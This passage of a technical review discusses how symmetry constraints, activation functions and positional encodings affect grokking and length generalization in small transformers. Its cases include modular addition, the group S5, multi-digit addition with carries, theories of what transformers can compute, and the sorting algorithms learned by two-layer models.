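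Weight decay, which often helps networks generalize on such tasks, is another possible explanation. The baselines had it, but the fully normalized sphere did not, and the other sphere combined it with normalization in a way that Yildirim found unstable even on addition. S₅ was also harder for every version of the network. One task where the sphere helps and one where it fails are not enough to show which difference between the tasks matters. The paper disclaims any incompatibility in principle between the sphere and S₅, but after a second kind of normalization also failed, it calls the task "fundamentally incompatible" with such constraints.

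Spheres can also help on tasks that aren't cyclic. Tiwari, Chauhan and Singh (2026), in *Radial Suppression Accelerates Algorithmic Generalization*, added a penalty to the training loss,

(‖h‖ − √d)² / d,

which pulls a vector h of d activations towards a sphere without forcing it to stay there. On addition modulo 97, an MLP generalized after 2,460 epochs with the penalty and 15,540 with strong weight decay. For a transformer the figures were 5,200 and 8,000. The penalty also cut the training of a larger transformer on ordinary three-digit addition from 22,500 steps to 9,800. Ordinary sums don't wrap round, although language models do store numbers partly on circles. At least some of the sphere's benefit is therefore probably a general effect of controlling the size of activations.

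### What the spectral tests show

Yildirim used two tests to check whether the faster networks had learned the Fourier algorithm. The first removed all but the five strongest frequencies from the scores. Accuracy stayed above 99% in the successful configurations, at 99.98% for LayerNorm and 99.96% for the fully normalized sphere. The second measured how much of the variation in the MLP's activations is explained by the waves cos(ω(a + b)) and sin(ω(a + b)) at each main frequency ω. The waves explained up to about 54% for LayerNorm, and 62.6% and 48.4% in the examples given for the fully normalized sphere. For the sphere with weight decay, they explained at most 29%, and less than 10% at several frequencies.

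These tests show that the networks rely mainly on a few waves, but they can't distinguish the Clock from the Pizza. The Pizza's score is the Clock's multiplied by a factor that doesn't involve the candidate answer c, so both algorithms use the same frequencies to rank answers and both would pass the first test. The second test can't separate them either, because even in an exact Pizza score with one frequency, a multiple of the Clock's score explains 8/π², or 81%, of the variation. Values around 50% or 60% in the activations, which also contain other terms, are consistent with either algorithm. Zhong and colleagues distinguished the two by checking how the scores depend on a − b. Yildirim's suggestion that the sphere steers networks away from the Pizza and towards the Clock therefore remains untested.

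The sphere with weight decay generalized almost as fast as the fully normalized sphere, and just as accurately, but the waves explained much less of its activity. So this kind of constraint can speed up generalization without making the mechanism easier to describe.

### Uniform attention and order

In a second experiment, Yildirim fixed the attention so that each of the three tokens (a, b and an equals sign) always had a weight of one third. The LayerNorm network and the fully normalized sphere both reached 100% accuracy within 20,000 epochs on all ten seeds, and the sphere with weight decay did so on six. In the LayerNorm run that the paper plots, training and test accuracy rose together.

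The comparison with learned attention doesn't isolate the effect of attention, however. At the higher learning rate, the LayerNorm network with learned attention also generalized on all ten seeds, in under 10,000 epochs. The optimizer settings differed too: the runs with uniform attention averaged squared gradients over roughly the last 50 updates, compared with 1,000 in the other runs. Zhong and colleagues' networks learned the Pizza algorithm when attention was constant, so if uniform attention does remove the delay, the Pizza is unlikely to cause that delay.

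Yildirim argues that uniform attention suits addition because it makes the network's output independent of the order of its inputs, which would build in a + b = b + a. But an appendix reports the same experiment on S₅, where order matters. Over five seeds, the networks reached an average peak accuracy of 99.1% with LayerNorm and 99.7% with RMSNorm, which would be impossible if they ignored order.

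To see why, count the pairs that commute, meaning that ab = ba. In any finite group, their number is the size of the group times the number of its conjugacy classes. The classes of S₅ correspond to the seven ways of writing 5 as a sum of positive whole numbers (5, 4 + 1, 3 + 2 and so on). So 120 × 7 = 840 of the 14,400 pairs commute. The other 13,560 form 6,780 couples, (a, b) and (b, a), whose correct answers differ. An order-blind network gives both members of a couple the same answer, so it gets at most one of them right. Its accuracy on the whole table is at most

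(840 + 6,780) / 14,400 = 52.9%.

On the held-out pairs alone, an order-blind network that fitted the training pairs as well as possible would get about 39% right, because it would repeat the training answer whenever the training set contained the same pair in reverse order. Even if it ignored the training pairs, it could not exceed about 67%.

So information about order must reach the output, but the paper doesn't explain how. Its list of settings doesn't mention positional encodings, and without them the equals sign would receive the same average for (a, b) as for (b, a). The network probably does use them, since *Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay* (Howe, 2026) lists learned positional encodings in a very similar transformer for this kind of task.

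Adding labels would not be enough, because swapping a and b leaves the sum of the tokens' vectors and the labels unchanged. But normalizing the labelled vectors before attention can reveal the order. For example, let a have the vector (1, 0), b the vector (0, 1), the first position the label (1, 0) and the second position the label (0, 0):

- With a first, the labelled vectors are (2, 0) and (0, 1), which add up to (2, 1). Scaled to length 1, they add up to (1, 1).
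- With b first, the labelled vectors are (1, 1) and (1, 0), which also add up to (2, 1). Scaled to length 1, they add up to (1.71, 0.71).

The label changes how much each vector shrinks, and the MLP can use the difference. If the network works this way, uniform attention keeps attention from depending on content but doesn't build in the swap symmetry, so the network still has to learn from examples that a + b = b + a.

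### Measuring symmetry during training

Researchers can also measure how closely a network obeys a symmetry as it trains. Hwang and Park (2026), in *Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks*, did this for one-layer transformers on six operations modulo 113, including addition and multiplication. To test whether a network treats a + b and b + a alike, they compared its probabilities p for the possible answers to (a, b) with its probabilities q for (b, a):

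violation = ½ (Σ p ln(p/q) + Σ q ln(q/p)).

The KL divergence is a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, and this symmetric version of it is zero when the two agree. If the network gives 8 a probability of 90% and 9 a probability of 10% for 3 + 5, and does the reverse for 5 + 3, the violation is 1.76. Hwang and Park measured associativity similarly, by comparing predictions for (x + y) + z and x + (y + z).

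Hwang and Park tracked 20 runs for each task. Runs with a violation below a certain level generally had perfect test accuracy, and runs above it generally did not. They propose that networks first memorize the training data, then acquire the symmetry and generalize, and finally arrange their representations into a regular shape such as a circle. They found similar patterns for distances in graphs and for comparisons such as "older than". The rules they tested on those tasks, such as transitivity, require several answers to be consistent with each other and are not symmetries in the usual sense.

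For addition, much of this correlation is unavoidable. A network that answers every pair correctly and confidently must have a low violation, and for associativity the reverse nearly holds. If the inner sums are correct, moving from (x + y, z) to (x, y + z) lowers the first number by y and raises the second by y. This is the opposite-shift symmetry that fills in almost the whole lookup table from 30% of its entries.

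A low violation of commutativity guarantees far less, because a network that adds the vectors for a and b has zero violation before training, when its answers are still random. The published plots also compare a run's violation at a given epoch with whether the run has generalized by that epoch, so they don't establish that a low violation predicts later success.

Even a measure that changes before generalization would be weak evidence of a cause. *Learned Structure Shows Up Earlier in the Task's Own Basis* (Sivasankar, 2026) tracked how many neurons favour the same representation of a group. An earlier version called this agreement a causal precursor of grokking, but the current version withdraws the claim. Memorization came before generalization in all 179 runs that generalized, and by a wider average margin than the agreement did. The time at which the neurons agreed was also only weakly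 correlated with the time of generalization (rank correlation 0.18).

Such a spectral measure can also miss structure that is already there if the researcher lists the answers in an unsuitable order. Modulo 7, the powers of 3 are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5, and in this order multiplying two numbers amounts to adding their positions, counted from zero. Sivasankar analysed 60 networks trained on multiplication modulo 59, 97 or 113. In all of them, the measure reached its threshold earlier with the answers in this kind of order than in numerical or random order. Part of this lead came from a higher starting level, but most of the networks still showed a lead after correcting for this.

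### Adding symmetry to the training loss

When Hwang and Park also added the symmetry violation to the training loss, the networks reached perfect test accuracy in fewer steps on modular addition, graph distances and comparisons. The speedup was up to a hundredfold for a two-layer network trained on 80% of the addition pairs without weight decay. Penalties that only favoured simpler representations helped less.

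This is causal evidence that pushing a network towards a symmetry can speed up generalization. But the penalty may also give the network information that the training labels lack. If it trains the network to give (x + y, z) and (x, y + z) the same answer, a single labelled pair can provide the answer for a whole orbit. So the speedup doesn't show that ordinary networks, which train without the penalty, generalize because they acquire the symmetry first.

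To aid training, Howe added a loss, based only on the existing labels, that pulled together the internal vectors of training examples with the same a + b modulo 97. In other runs, the loss grouped examples by a − b or at random. Within 50,000 epochs, the network generalized in 22 of 30 runs with the correct grouping, 14 of 15 with the a − b grouping, and none of 20 with random groups. The network needs the same waves to represent a − b as a + b. Howe concludes that networks generalize when the extra loss promotes features that the solution can use, even if the loss combines them wrongly.

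However, all ten runs without the extra loss also generalized, so the correct grouping made success less reliable. At the loss's highest strength, six of ten runs with the correct grouping generalized faster than the baseline with the same seed, by a factor of at most 2.75. The loss also made the weights grow much larger. When Howe held the weights' total size at a low constant value and kept the correct grouping, all ten runs generalized, and the median speedup rose from 1.25 to 8.6. Controlling weight size requires no knowledge of addition, so this result also suggests that part of the sphere's benefit has little to do with symmetry.

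### Neurons that compute waves

Huang and Li (2025), in *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition*, used a sine instead of the usual ReLU as the activation function, the formula that turns a neuron's input into its output. Their two-layer networks add m numbers modulo p. The input records only how often each number occurs, so the order of the numbers cannot affect the output.

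Two sine neurons are enough for exact addition. Suppose each occurrence of a number s adds 2πs/p to a neuron's input. The total is 2πS/p, where S is the ordinary sum of the list. One neuron outputs sin(2πS/p). The other adds a quarter turn to its input and outputs cos(2πS/p). The output layer can combine them into the score

cos(2πc/p) · cos(2πS/p) + sin(2πc/p) · sin(2πS/p) = cos(2π(S − c)/p)

for each candidate c. This is the Clock's score. The length of the list doesn't appear in the formula, so the same two neurons work for every length.

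ReLU networks can't do this if their neurons have no bias, which is a constant added to the input. Multiplying all the counts by a positive number multiplies every score by the same number, so the highest score stays the highest. Such a network therefore gives the same answer for a list of two 1s as for a list of three 1s, although the sums are 2 and 3. Even if every list has the same length m, the network needs at least (m − p)/(p + 2) neurons to add the numbers modulo p. For example, it needs at least 83 neurons to find the last digit of the sum of 1,000 digits.

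Huang and Li trained sine and ReLU networks on lists of 2 to 19 numbers. With enough data, the sine networks remained almost perfectly accurate on lists of up to 811 numbers, while the ReLU networks performed poorly even at the training lengths and fell to chance on longer lists. Neither kind had bias terms, so the ReLU networks could not have been exactly right at every length. The comparison was less one-sided in a one-layer transformer, where the sine version still needed far fewer examples than versions with ReLU or GELU, a smoother alternative.

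A sine activation makes periodic rules easy to express, but training still has to find a frequency that fits the modulus. In principle, a single sine with a suitable frequency can even fit any yes-or-no labels on certain arbitrarily large sets of whole numbers. The two-neuron network is easy to understand because its weights were worked out by hand. Huang and Li's experiments measured the accuracy of the trained networks but didn't test whether those networks had learned the same simple mechanism.

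## Experiments on positional encodings and longer inputs

Addition is the standard test of whether a positional encoding helps a transformer handle longer inputs. Sabbaghi and colleagues ran this test alongside their proofs about a simpler task. They trained six-layer transformers on 100,000 sums of numbers with at most five digits, then tested them on longer numbers. The transformers produced all the digits of each answer at once, and an answer counted as correct only if every digit was right.

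The input had a fixed length. Padding tokens filled the space to the left of each number, so when each number had room for 20 digits, matching digits of the two numbers were always 21 places apart. A longer number therefore put digits in places that had held only padding during training, without lengthening the input.

### From five digits to fifty

Accuracy collapsed with an absolute encoding as soon as the numbers had six digits. With a relative encoding, it declined gradually but stayed high as the numbers grew towards 50 digits. It also fluctuated a lot during training, and the researchers used a small set of longer sums to choose which checkpoint to report. The result therefore shows that a relative encoding makes this accuracy possible, but training may not reach it every time.

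Accuracy fell abruptly at exactly 50 digits. In training, padding had always separated the plus sign from the second number, but 50-digit numbers left no room for padding. Sabbaghi and colleagues conclude that the network depended on the padding, which is irrelevant to addition.

They also tried to teach the symmetry through data augmentation. They kept the absolute encoding and added shifted copies of the training sums, with the same number of zeros at the end of both numbers. The model then solved 99.7% of new shifted sums according to the paper's table (over 99.9% according to its text), but only 81% of ordinary ten-digit sums. Most of the errors were in the last digit, which was right only 90% of the time even though it is the only digit that never needs a carry.

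The augmented data may explain the errors. Each training sum has at most five digits before zeros are added. So in every training example where either number has a digit beyond the fifth place, both numbers and the answer end in 0. Most ten-digit sums break this rule. A network that followed it strictly would get only about a tenth of the last digits right, so the trained network can have followed it only in part. Sabbaghi and colleagues attribute the errors to a false correlation of this kind and compare it to the untrained products of labels in their proof.

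In multiplication, only one of the two numbers has the shift symmetry. For example, 3 × 4,297 = 12,891 and 3 × 42,970 = 128,910. The extra zero shifts the second number and the product, but the multiplier, 3, stays in place and multiplies every digit the same way at any distance. A relative encoding uses a different vector for each distance, so Sabbaghi and colleagues gave each digit of the multiplier a single vector for all distances and kept the relative encoding for everything else. They trained this model to multiply three-digit numbers by numbers of up to five digits. The model kept 90% of its original accuracy when the second number had 16 digits, while a model with only the relative encoding failed. Multiplication needed a larger network (nine layers) and five times as many examples, and accuracy fell again when the number filled the available width of 20 digits.

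### Labels for matching digits

In ordinary text, matching digits aren't a fixed distance apart. With up to 20 random tokens around and between the numbers, Sabbaghi and colleagues tied the position vectors to each digit's place in its own number. The model generalized about as well as before. Several other groups have marked matching digits directly.

In an early attempt, *Investigating the Limitations of Transformers with Simple Arithmetic Tasks* (2021) gave each digit a code for its place, but the code for a given place changed with the length of the number. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022) tested whether unfamiliar positions explained all the errors on longer inputs. It randomly shifted the position numbers during training so that training covered every position in the test. This improved accuracy on longer inputs but didn't make it perfect.

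*The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* then compared five options on ten tasks, including copying, addition and sorting. The models had about 107 million weights, and each combination of task and encoding had three runs. On most tasks, the models trained on lengths up to 20 and were tested on lengths up to 40. Models without positional encoding (NoPE) did as well as or better than those with T5's relative encoding, ALiBi came in the middle, and sinusoidal absolute encodings and rotary encodings did poorly. The NoPE models' attention patterns also most resembled those of the T5 models. The networks therefore developed something like a relative encoding even when they were given none.

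On longer sums, this ranking didn't hold. Zhou, Alon and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly*, trained models on sums of up to 40 digits and reached over 98% accuracy at 100 digits. They combined four devices:

- FIRE, an encoding that expresses each distance as a fraction of the current position, on a logarithmic scale. The fraction never exceeds 1, however long the input is.
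- Random position numbers during training, drawn in increasing order from a range larger than the test needs.
- Reversed numbers, so that the model writes the last digit of the answer first.
- Index hints, which are letters that mark matching digits. For example, 42 + 39 = 81 becomes a4b2 + a3b9 = a8b1 before reversal.

FIRE isn't exactly symmetric under shifts, because the same distance is a smaller fraction of a later position, but it did better than NoPE and rotary encodings. Without the index hints, no encoding generalized to longer sums, and NoPE and FIRE did poorly even on 40-digit sums, which were in the training range. Models trained without hints on ten-digit sums often misaligned the digits of eleven-digit numbers, adding a digit to the neighbour of the correct one.

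The 98% figure comes from the best of ten runs that differed only in their starting weights. All ten fitted the training data almost perfectly, but their accuracy on longer sums varied widely. The order of the training examples also made a large difference. More data may not solve this. Yang and colleagues point to experiments in which models trained on 30 digits were tested on 60, and extra data made little difference beyond a certain amount. They add that the scaling laws for a language model's loss do not predict length generalization.

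Index hints double the length of the input, and the model also has to write them in its answer. Two papers from May 2024 put the same information into the positional encoding instead. *Position Coupling* (Cho, Cha and colleagues, 2024) gave digits with the same place value the same label. In its format, 653 + 49 = 702 becomes 653 + 049 = 2070, because 49 and 702 are each padded with a zero and the answer is then reversed. If the labels start at 6, the digits of both 653 and 049 get the labels 6, 7 and 8, and the digits of 2070 get 8, 7, 6 and 5. The starting label was random during training so that every label was trained.

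McLeish, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings*, reversed all the numbers and labelled each digit by its distance from the start of its number, using what they called Abacus embeddings. During training, they added a random offset of up to 100 to the labels. Training on 20-digit numbers therefore covered labels up to about 120, and the models could add numbers of up to about 120 digits.

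| Study | Digits in training | Accuracy on longer sums | Basis of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | up to 40 | over 98% at 100 digits | best of 10 runs |
| McLeish and colleagues | up to 20 | 92.9% to 99.1% on average up to 100 digits, depending on the architecture | mean of 3 runs |
| Cho and colleagues | up to 30 | over 95% up to 200 digits | median of 8 runs |

The medians and means are stronger evidence than the best run, although Cho and colleagues chose the checkpoint in each run by its loss on 200-digit sums. They also tested a model with random starting labels that did not share labels between matching digits. Its training covered every label too, but it failed on longer sums. Training every label is therefore not enough, and the benefit comes from the shared labels.

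Shared labels also solve part of the task by lining up the columns, so the network only has to learn how to add a column and pass on a carry. Cho and colleagues found that one layer was enough and six layers did slightly worse. They suggest that larger networks more easily learn shortcuts that work only at the training lengths.

These labels help only with the kind of length they describe. McLeish and colleagues trained models to sort lists of up to ten numbers with up to ten digits each. When the numbers grew to 30 digits, models with Abacus embeddings were more accurate than those with FIRE (68.6% versus 55.3%). When the lists grew to 30 numbers, models with Abacus embeddings were less accurate (9.7% versus 21.4%), because the Abacus labels don't record which number in the list a digit belongs to. In multiplication, Abacus embeddings gave nearly perfect accuracy only within the training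 range of 15 digits.

Progress since then has come partly from longer training examples. Cho and colleagues trained on sums of up to 160 digits and reached 500 digits. Cho and others later extended the approach to sums of more than two numbers by having the model write out intermediate steps. *Exact Learning of Arithmetic with Differentiable Agents* (2025) reports that longer training improved length generalization for addition and multiplication, in binary and in decimal.

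### Carries and layouts

Longer sums can also contain longer chains of carries, and no positional encoding removes this difficulty. For example, 4,457 + 5,542 = 9,999, but 4,457 + 5,545 = 10,002. Changing the last digit of one number changes every digit of the answer, because each of the other columns adds up to 9 and passes the carry on.

Sabbaghi and colleagues found that accuracy fell as these chains got longer. Carries in neighbouring columns did little harm by themselves. A column that adds up to 10 or more produces a carry whatever is to its right, so the network needs to use the columns further back only when a column adds up to 9. On 40-digit sums, the models handled long chains better when half of the training examples came from a distribution in which all chain lengths were equally common. The longest chains in the test were longer than any in training, so training on hard short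 sums helped with harder long ones.

Zhou and colleagues, by contrast, found that their model made errors about equally often with and without a carry. The order of writing probably explains the difference. Their model wrote the last digit first, so it could use the digits it had already written. In the second sum above, the hundreds digits 4 and 5 add up to 9, but the model has written 0 beneath them. A carry must therefore have come in, and another must go out. The previous column is enough to determine each carry, however long the chain of carries is. The model of Sabbaghi and colleagues wrote all its digits at once, so it had no earlier ones to use.

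The review *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that ALiBi, which favours nearby tokens, harms addition because a carry can depend on distant digits. This applies when the model writes the most significant digit first or all digits at once. When the model writes the digits in reverse order, each carry comes from the previous step, but ALiBi still penalizes attention between matching digits according to their distance.

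A model can fail when the numbers stay the same and only their layout changes. *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs* (Shintani, 2026) reports experiments with tiny transformers trained on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. These examples contain all 200 combinations of two digits and an incoming carry, so they cover every local rule of addition. With an absolute encoding, the model solved 92% of these sums, but only 0.08% when the same numbers had an extra zero in front, as in 049 + 007 = 0056. Simplified versions of position coupling and other structured encodings also scored close to zero on the padded sums.

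Adding this layout to the training data raised accuracy on it to 44%. But the added examples were the same sums as in the test, and the model still solved no real three-digit sums without a carry into the hundreds. In two-digit sums, the hundreds digit of the answer is always 0 or 1, and the model still treated that digit as a sign of a carry. Shintani then reduced the errors step by step by adding three-digit examples aimed at each error.

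This experiment is only weak evidence against structured encodings. The networks had one layer and vectors of only 16 numbers, and the version with digit-aware labels solved 43% of the sums it had trained on. All the training sums also had the same layout, whereas Cho and colleagues trained on many lengths. The experiment does show that a model can learn every local rule and still fail to apply the rules in a new place.

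### Nine encodings and seven theories

The broadest current test, by Altabaa and colleagues, covers tasks well beyond arithmetic. They trained causal transformers on inputs of size 8 to 32 and tested them on sizes up to 256. They combined nine positional encodings, including two versions of NoPE, with three model sizes, from two to eight layers, and trained each of the 27 combinations five times per task. They counted a task as solved if at least one trained model scored 90% or higher at every test size, on a scale where guessing scores zero. This criterion tests whether training can find a solution at all, even if most runs fail.

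Different encodings worked on different tasks:

- Indexing asks for the symbol at a given position, such as the seventh. Sinusoidal absolute encodings generalized. All the requested positions were among the first 20, so longer inputs didn't introduce new ones.
- On the basic induction task, relative encodings succeeded, and 5 of the 27 combinations generalized to size 256.
- Bracket matching with unlimited nesting asks which brackets may legally come next. Only NoPE with a start token succeeded, in one of five runs at one model size.

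These results fit the rule of thumb that absolute encodings suit tasks that depend on fixed positions, and relative encodings suit those that depend on fixed distances. The seventh symbol stays the seventh when the input grows, and in induction the answer always comes right after the earlier occurrence of the current symbol. Bracket matching with one type of bracket needs neither encoding, because a running count is enough and a causal model can keep one without positional encodings. No single encoding suits all three tasks, because an encoding that helps with one task distinguishes cases that the model should treat alike in another.

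A suitable encoding is not enough on its own. Induction generalized only with a single look-up, and chains of two or three look-ups did not generalize with any encoding. Binary addition also failed. None of the nine encodings marks matching digits, and the training set had only 8,192 examples, compared with 20 million for McLeish and colleagues. When the networks had to decide whether a graph contains a certain link, they failed if training gave only the final answer. When training also labelled every link as a match or not, and the question came before the list of links, one model with a relative encoding generalized to graphs with 256 nodes.

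Altabaa and colleagues then compared the outcomes with the predictions of seven theories about which tasks transformers can solve. Each theory replaces the transformer with something simpler:

| Theory | Simplified picture | Correct predictions about longer inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Star-free | each head attends to exactly one position, in causal order | 10 of 16 |
| AC⁰ | logic circuits of fixed depth | 8 of 16 |
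| TC⁰ | the same circuits with gates that can count votes | 8 of 16 |
| C-RASP | heads only count earlier positions | 13 of 16 |
| MPC | many computers exchange messages in a few rounds | 8 of 16 |
| BAPO | only a short summary and a few tokens pass from the start of the input to the rest | 8 of 16 |
| Sensitivity | a task is hard if changing one bit often changes the answer | 5 of 6 |

Only six of the 16 tasks had a solution that generalized, so always predicting failure would have been right on the other ten. Only C-RASP and Sensitivity did well by this standard, and Sensitivity makes predictions for just six of the tasks.

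Star-free, AC⁰ and BAPO cannot represent a count over the whole input, so they wrongly predict that transformers will fail to decide whether at least half of the bits are ones. C-RASP can represent such a count but leaves out content-dependent attention, so it wrongly predicts failure on induction. TC⁰ and MPC permit more computation than small transformers learned to do, so they predict success on almost every task. Every theory that applies to brackets nested at most four deep predicts success on that task, but no model generalized.

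A theory can also make a correct prediction for the wrong reason. Several predict failure on parity because their simplified transformers cannot express it. But in a separate experiment with eight-bit strings, the networks reached only 50% to 59% accuracy on their training data, although only 256 such strings exist. Altabaa and colleagues conclude that the obstacle is training, which only the Sensitivity theory addresses.

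The researchers also tested five large language models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, all older than the leading models of late 2026. Without written reasoning, these models reliably solved only tasks that amount to finding one item in a list, and they failed on long majority questions that small transformers trained on that task could answer. With written reasoning, GPT-5 solved most of the tasks up to size 128, but not binary addition.

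### Longer distances and diluted attention

*Distance generalization in transformers* (Nevermann and Gros, 2026) separated the effect of new distances from that of new positions by keeping every input at 256 tokens. The model had to copy ten tokens after a delay, which ranged from 15 to 25 tokens in training and up to 120 in the tests. In the best of five runs for each encoding, NoPE generalized best to new delays and rotary encodings did worst. Every position had appeared in training, so new positions can't explain the failures.

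The task's symmetry may explain this. The correct copy is the same whatever the delay, but a relative encoding represents a delay of 20 differently from a delay of 60. A model that is symmetric under shifts of the whole input can therefore still be sensitive to a longer delay. However, small NoPE models, which have no positional encoding, struggled to learn the copying task even at the training delays.

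Nevermann and Gros also trained models simultaneously on full copying with delays of 15 to 25 and on copying only the even numbers with delays of 45 to 55. With NoPE or ALiBi, adding the second task improved full copying at delays near 50 but made it worse at its training delays. Models with rotary encodings transferred less between the tasks but avoided this damage. Treating distances as separate cases can therefore limit transfer but also protect what a model has learned.

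Even when a head attends to the right place, a longer input can weaken its attention. In *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize*, Singh, Mishra and Raut (2026) trained a single head on inputs of 8 to 16 tokens to copy the token one place before the last. At 48 tokens, a head with a learned absolute encoding got 7% right, close to the 5% expected from guessing, and a head with a rotary encoding got 83%. The rotary head still attended most strongly to the correct position at every length and in every run, but each additional token takes a small share of the attention. According to their fitted curve, the correct token's share falls from about 87% at 16 tokens to 54% at 48.

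The rotary result is consistent with the poor results for rotary encodings on other tasks, because here the target is always at the same distance. When Singh and colleagues moved the target one place further back, ALiBi failed too, since it always favours the nearest tokens. T5's encoding could find the target, but it gives all distant tokens the same score, which left more attention on them and reduced accuracy to 44%.

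### Correct answers from an incomplete rule

The rotary head's accuracy fell although it continued to follow the right rule. A network could also score almost perfectly on long sums with a wrong rule. For example, it could compute each carry from only the four columns to the right, and output no carry if each of those columns adds up to 9. It would make a mistake only when a carry passes through four such columns in a row. In random sums, a column produces a carry by itself 45% of the time and adds up to 9 only 10% of the time, so the network would get about one 100-digit sum in 230 wrong, which is an accuracy of more than 99.5%.

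For 444,445 + 555,555, the same network would answer 900,000 instead of 1,000,000. Random sums would rarely reveal the problem, even at 100 digits, but a test with longer and longer chains of carries, like that of Sabbaghi and colleagues, would reveal it immediately.

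## The algorithms inside models that do and do not handle longer inputs

Two networks can have the same architecture and both score perfectly at their training length, yet use different algorithms, only one of which works on longer inputs. *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes* (Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues, 2026) reports this in small transformers trained to sort. Each input was a list of 16 different whole numbers in random order, and the model had to write them out from smallest to largest. After writing 12, for example, it had to find the smallest number in the list that was greater than 12.

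A single attention layer is enough for this task, but the models had two, with one head each and no positional encoding. Every training run used the same data in the same order, and only the random starting weights differed.

### Two ways to sort

When the researchers removed the second attention layer from trained models, some still sorted perfectly and the rest got almost every list wrong. The researchers call the first group single-stage and the second two-stage. No model could sort without its first attention layer. Two-stage models stayed almost perfectly accurate on much longer lists, but single-stage models did not.

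The gaps between neighbouring values help explain the difference. In a random list of K numbers between 1 and N, the average gap is (N + 1)/(K + 1). With numbers up to 256, this is about 15 for a list of 16 and 2 for a list of 128. A list of 256 contains every number, so every gap is 1. Single-stage models can't reliably handle such small gaps. Even at the training length, they fail on consecutive integers, such as the numbers from 40 to 55 in random order. Random lists of 16 almost never look like this, so the models' measured accuracy was still 100%.

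In a single-stage model, attention spreads over several numbers just above the current one, and the researchers think the later MLPs choose among them. At the training length, about 3.6 numbers each received more than 4% of the attention, compared with 1.5 in each layer of a two-stage model. On lists eight times as long, the count in the first layer was 8.7 in single-stage models and 3.1 in two-stage models.

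In two-stage models, each layer's role depends on the gap between the current number and the next one. Without the second attention layer, most of these models could still find the next number when the gap was 1. The researchers also forced each layer's attention onto a number they chose and checked whether the model then wrote that number. For the first layer, they counted only its direct effect on the answer, not its effect through the second layer. At a gap of 1, either layer could change the answer, though this varied widely between models. At gaps of 20 or more, the first layer had almost no direct effect, while the second nearly always determined the answer.

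The first layer can also narrow the second layer's search. Suppose the model has just written 250 and the list also contains 263, 281 and 340. If the first layer attends to 281, the second only has to search between 250 and 281, where it finds 263. To test this, Gatmiry and colleagues forced the first layer to attend to various numbers above 250. The number the second layer favoured usually lay between 250 and the forced number, and it rose with the forced number until it levelled off near 300. The pattern broke down when the forced number was very close to 250, so narrowing probably helps more with medium gaps than with the smallest ones.

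Like a second layer, a second head or longer training lists can help models handle longer inputs. Models with two heads per layer handled longer lists whether or not they used their second layer, and so did one-layer models with two heads. Longer training lists made single-stage models more robust. With numbers up to 256, those trained on lists of 32 got 89% of predictions right on consecutive integers, and those trained on lists of 64 got all of them right. But large gaps are rarer in longer lists, and the largest gap a model could handle shrank as the training length grew.

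Using the second layer can even be a disadvantage. Among models that learned to find the smallest of 16 numbers between 1 and 4,096, single-stage models did better on longer lists. Two-stage models made mistakes when many numbers were close to the minimum, which happens more often in longer lists. On average, the smallest two numbers are about 240 apart in a list of 16 and about 16 apart in a list of 256. Single-stage models had more trouble with repeated numbers. For the minimum to get more attention than n copies of another number, its score must exceed theirs by more than the natural logarithm of n, and the researchers suggest that a second layer helps with this. In a third task, making change by always using the largest possible coin, models that relied more on the second layer tended to generalize better, but the correlation was weaker than for sorting.

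### The symmetry that sorting models lack

Small changes to the starting weights were enough to change which algorithm the models learned. With numbers up to 128 and starting weights of the same typical size (0.01) in both layers, 26% of the models became two-stage. All of them did when the size was raised to 0.013 in the second layer, and none did when it was raised to 0.012 in the first layer. The architecture and its symmetries were the same in every case, so they did not determine the algorithm.

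Reordering the input list doesn't change the sorted list. Single-stage models satisfy this symmetry exactly after their unused second attention layer is removed, because the first layer has no positional encoding and so treats a number the same at every position. In two-stage models, causal attention lets the order of the list affect the second layer, although that layer's scores barely depend on it. The single-stage models therefore respect the symmetry more exactly than the two-stage models, even though they fail on longer lists.

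Sorting has another symmetry, which neither kind of model has built in. If the numbers in a list are replaced without changing their order by size, the sorted list changes by the same replacement. For example, replacing 3, 8 and 20 with 41, 42 and 43 keeps them in the same order. The invertible increasing functions on the real numbers form a group. Together with reorderings, they can turn any list of 16 different numbers into any other such list. A network with both symmetries that sorted one of these lists correctly would sort them all correctly, including lists of consecutive integers.

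These transformers instead receive each number as an arbitrary label with its own learned vector, so they have to learn from examples that 42 comes after 41. What they learn also varies with the size of the numbers. In one test without the second attention layer, accuracy at a gap of 1 was close to chance for small numbers and close to perfect above about 250. A designer could build in the missing symmetry by giving the network only comparisons between numbers, but the designer would then be doing much of the sorting. The symmetry also wouldn't guarantee anything about lists of 17 numbers, because it never turns a list of 16 into a list of 17.

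### Positional encodings and readable programs

Gatmiry and colleagues left out positional encodings partly because, in preliminary experiments, models with them learned more complicated algorithms that were harder to interpret. Tokens in these models attended to themselves, and the models' accuracy came to depend on this. These observations are informal, and the paper gives no measurements for them.

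Other sorting models were readable despite their absolute encodings. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) rewrote trained transformers as programs in a language related to C-RASP. They then deleted and simplified lines as long as the program still gave the model's complete answer on at least 90% of inputs. The program for a four-layer model that finds the most frequent symbol in a string shrank from 16 million lines to three.

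In the sorting program, each number attends most strongly to numbers slightly above it, and the next step keeps the one with the most attention. If no larger number exists, attention spreads thinly and the program ends the list. All ten of the one-layer, one-head sorting models could be simplified in this way, and all ten handled longer lists. The training data may explain why they succeeded where single-stage models failed. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues used inputs of varying length up to 50 and numbers up to 150, so neighboring numbers in a sorted list of 50 are only about 3 apart on average.

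Across tasks, models that generalized to longer inputs were much easier to turn into short programs. Of 17 regular languages, 14 had a model that generalized, and the method for extracting programs worked on nine of these models. It failed on the models for the other three languages, which didn't generalize. However, the program had to match the model on inputs of up to 150 symbols, including lengths at which a failing model's answers may be erratic. When the program had to match only at the training lengths, the method worked on three of six models that were accurate at those lengths but failed on longer inputs. A model can therefore have a readable algorithm that works only at the lengths it was trained on.

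### Heads that follow positions or symbols

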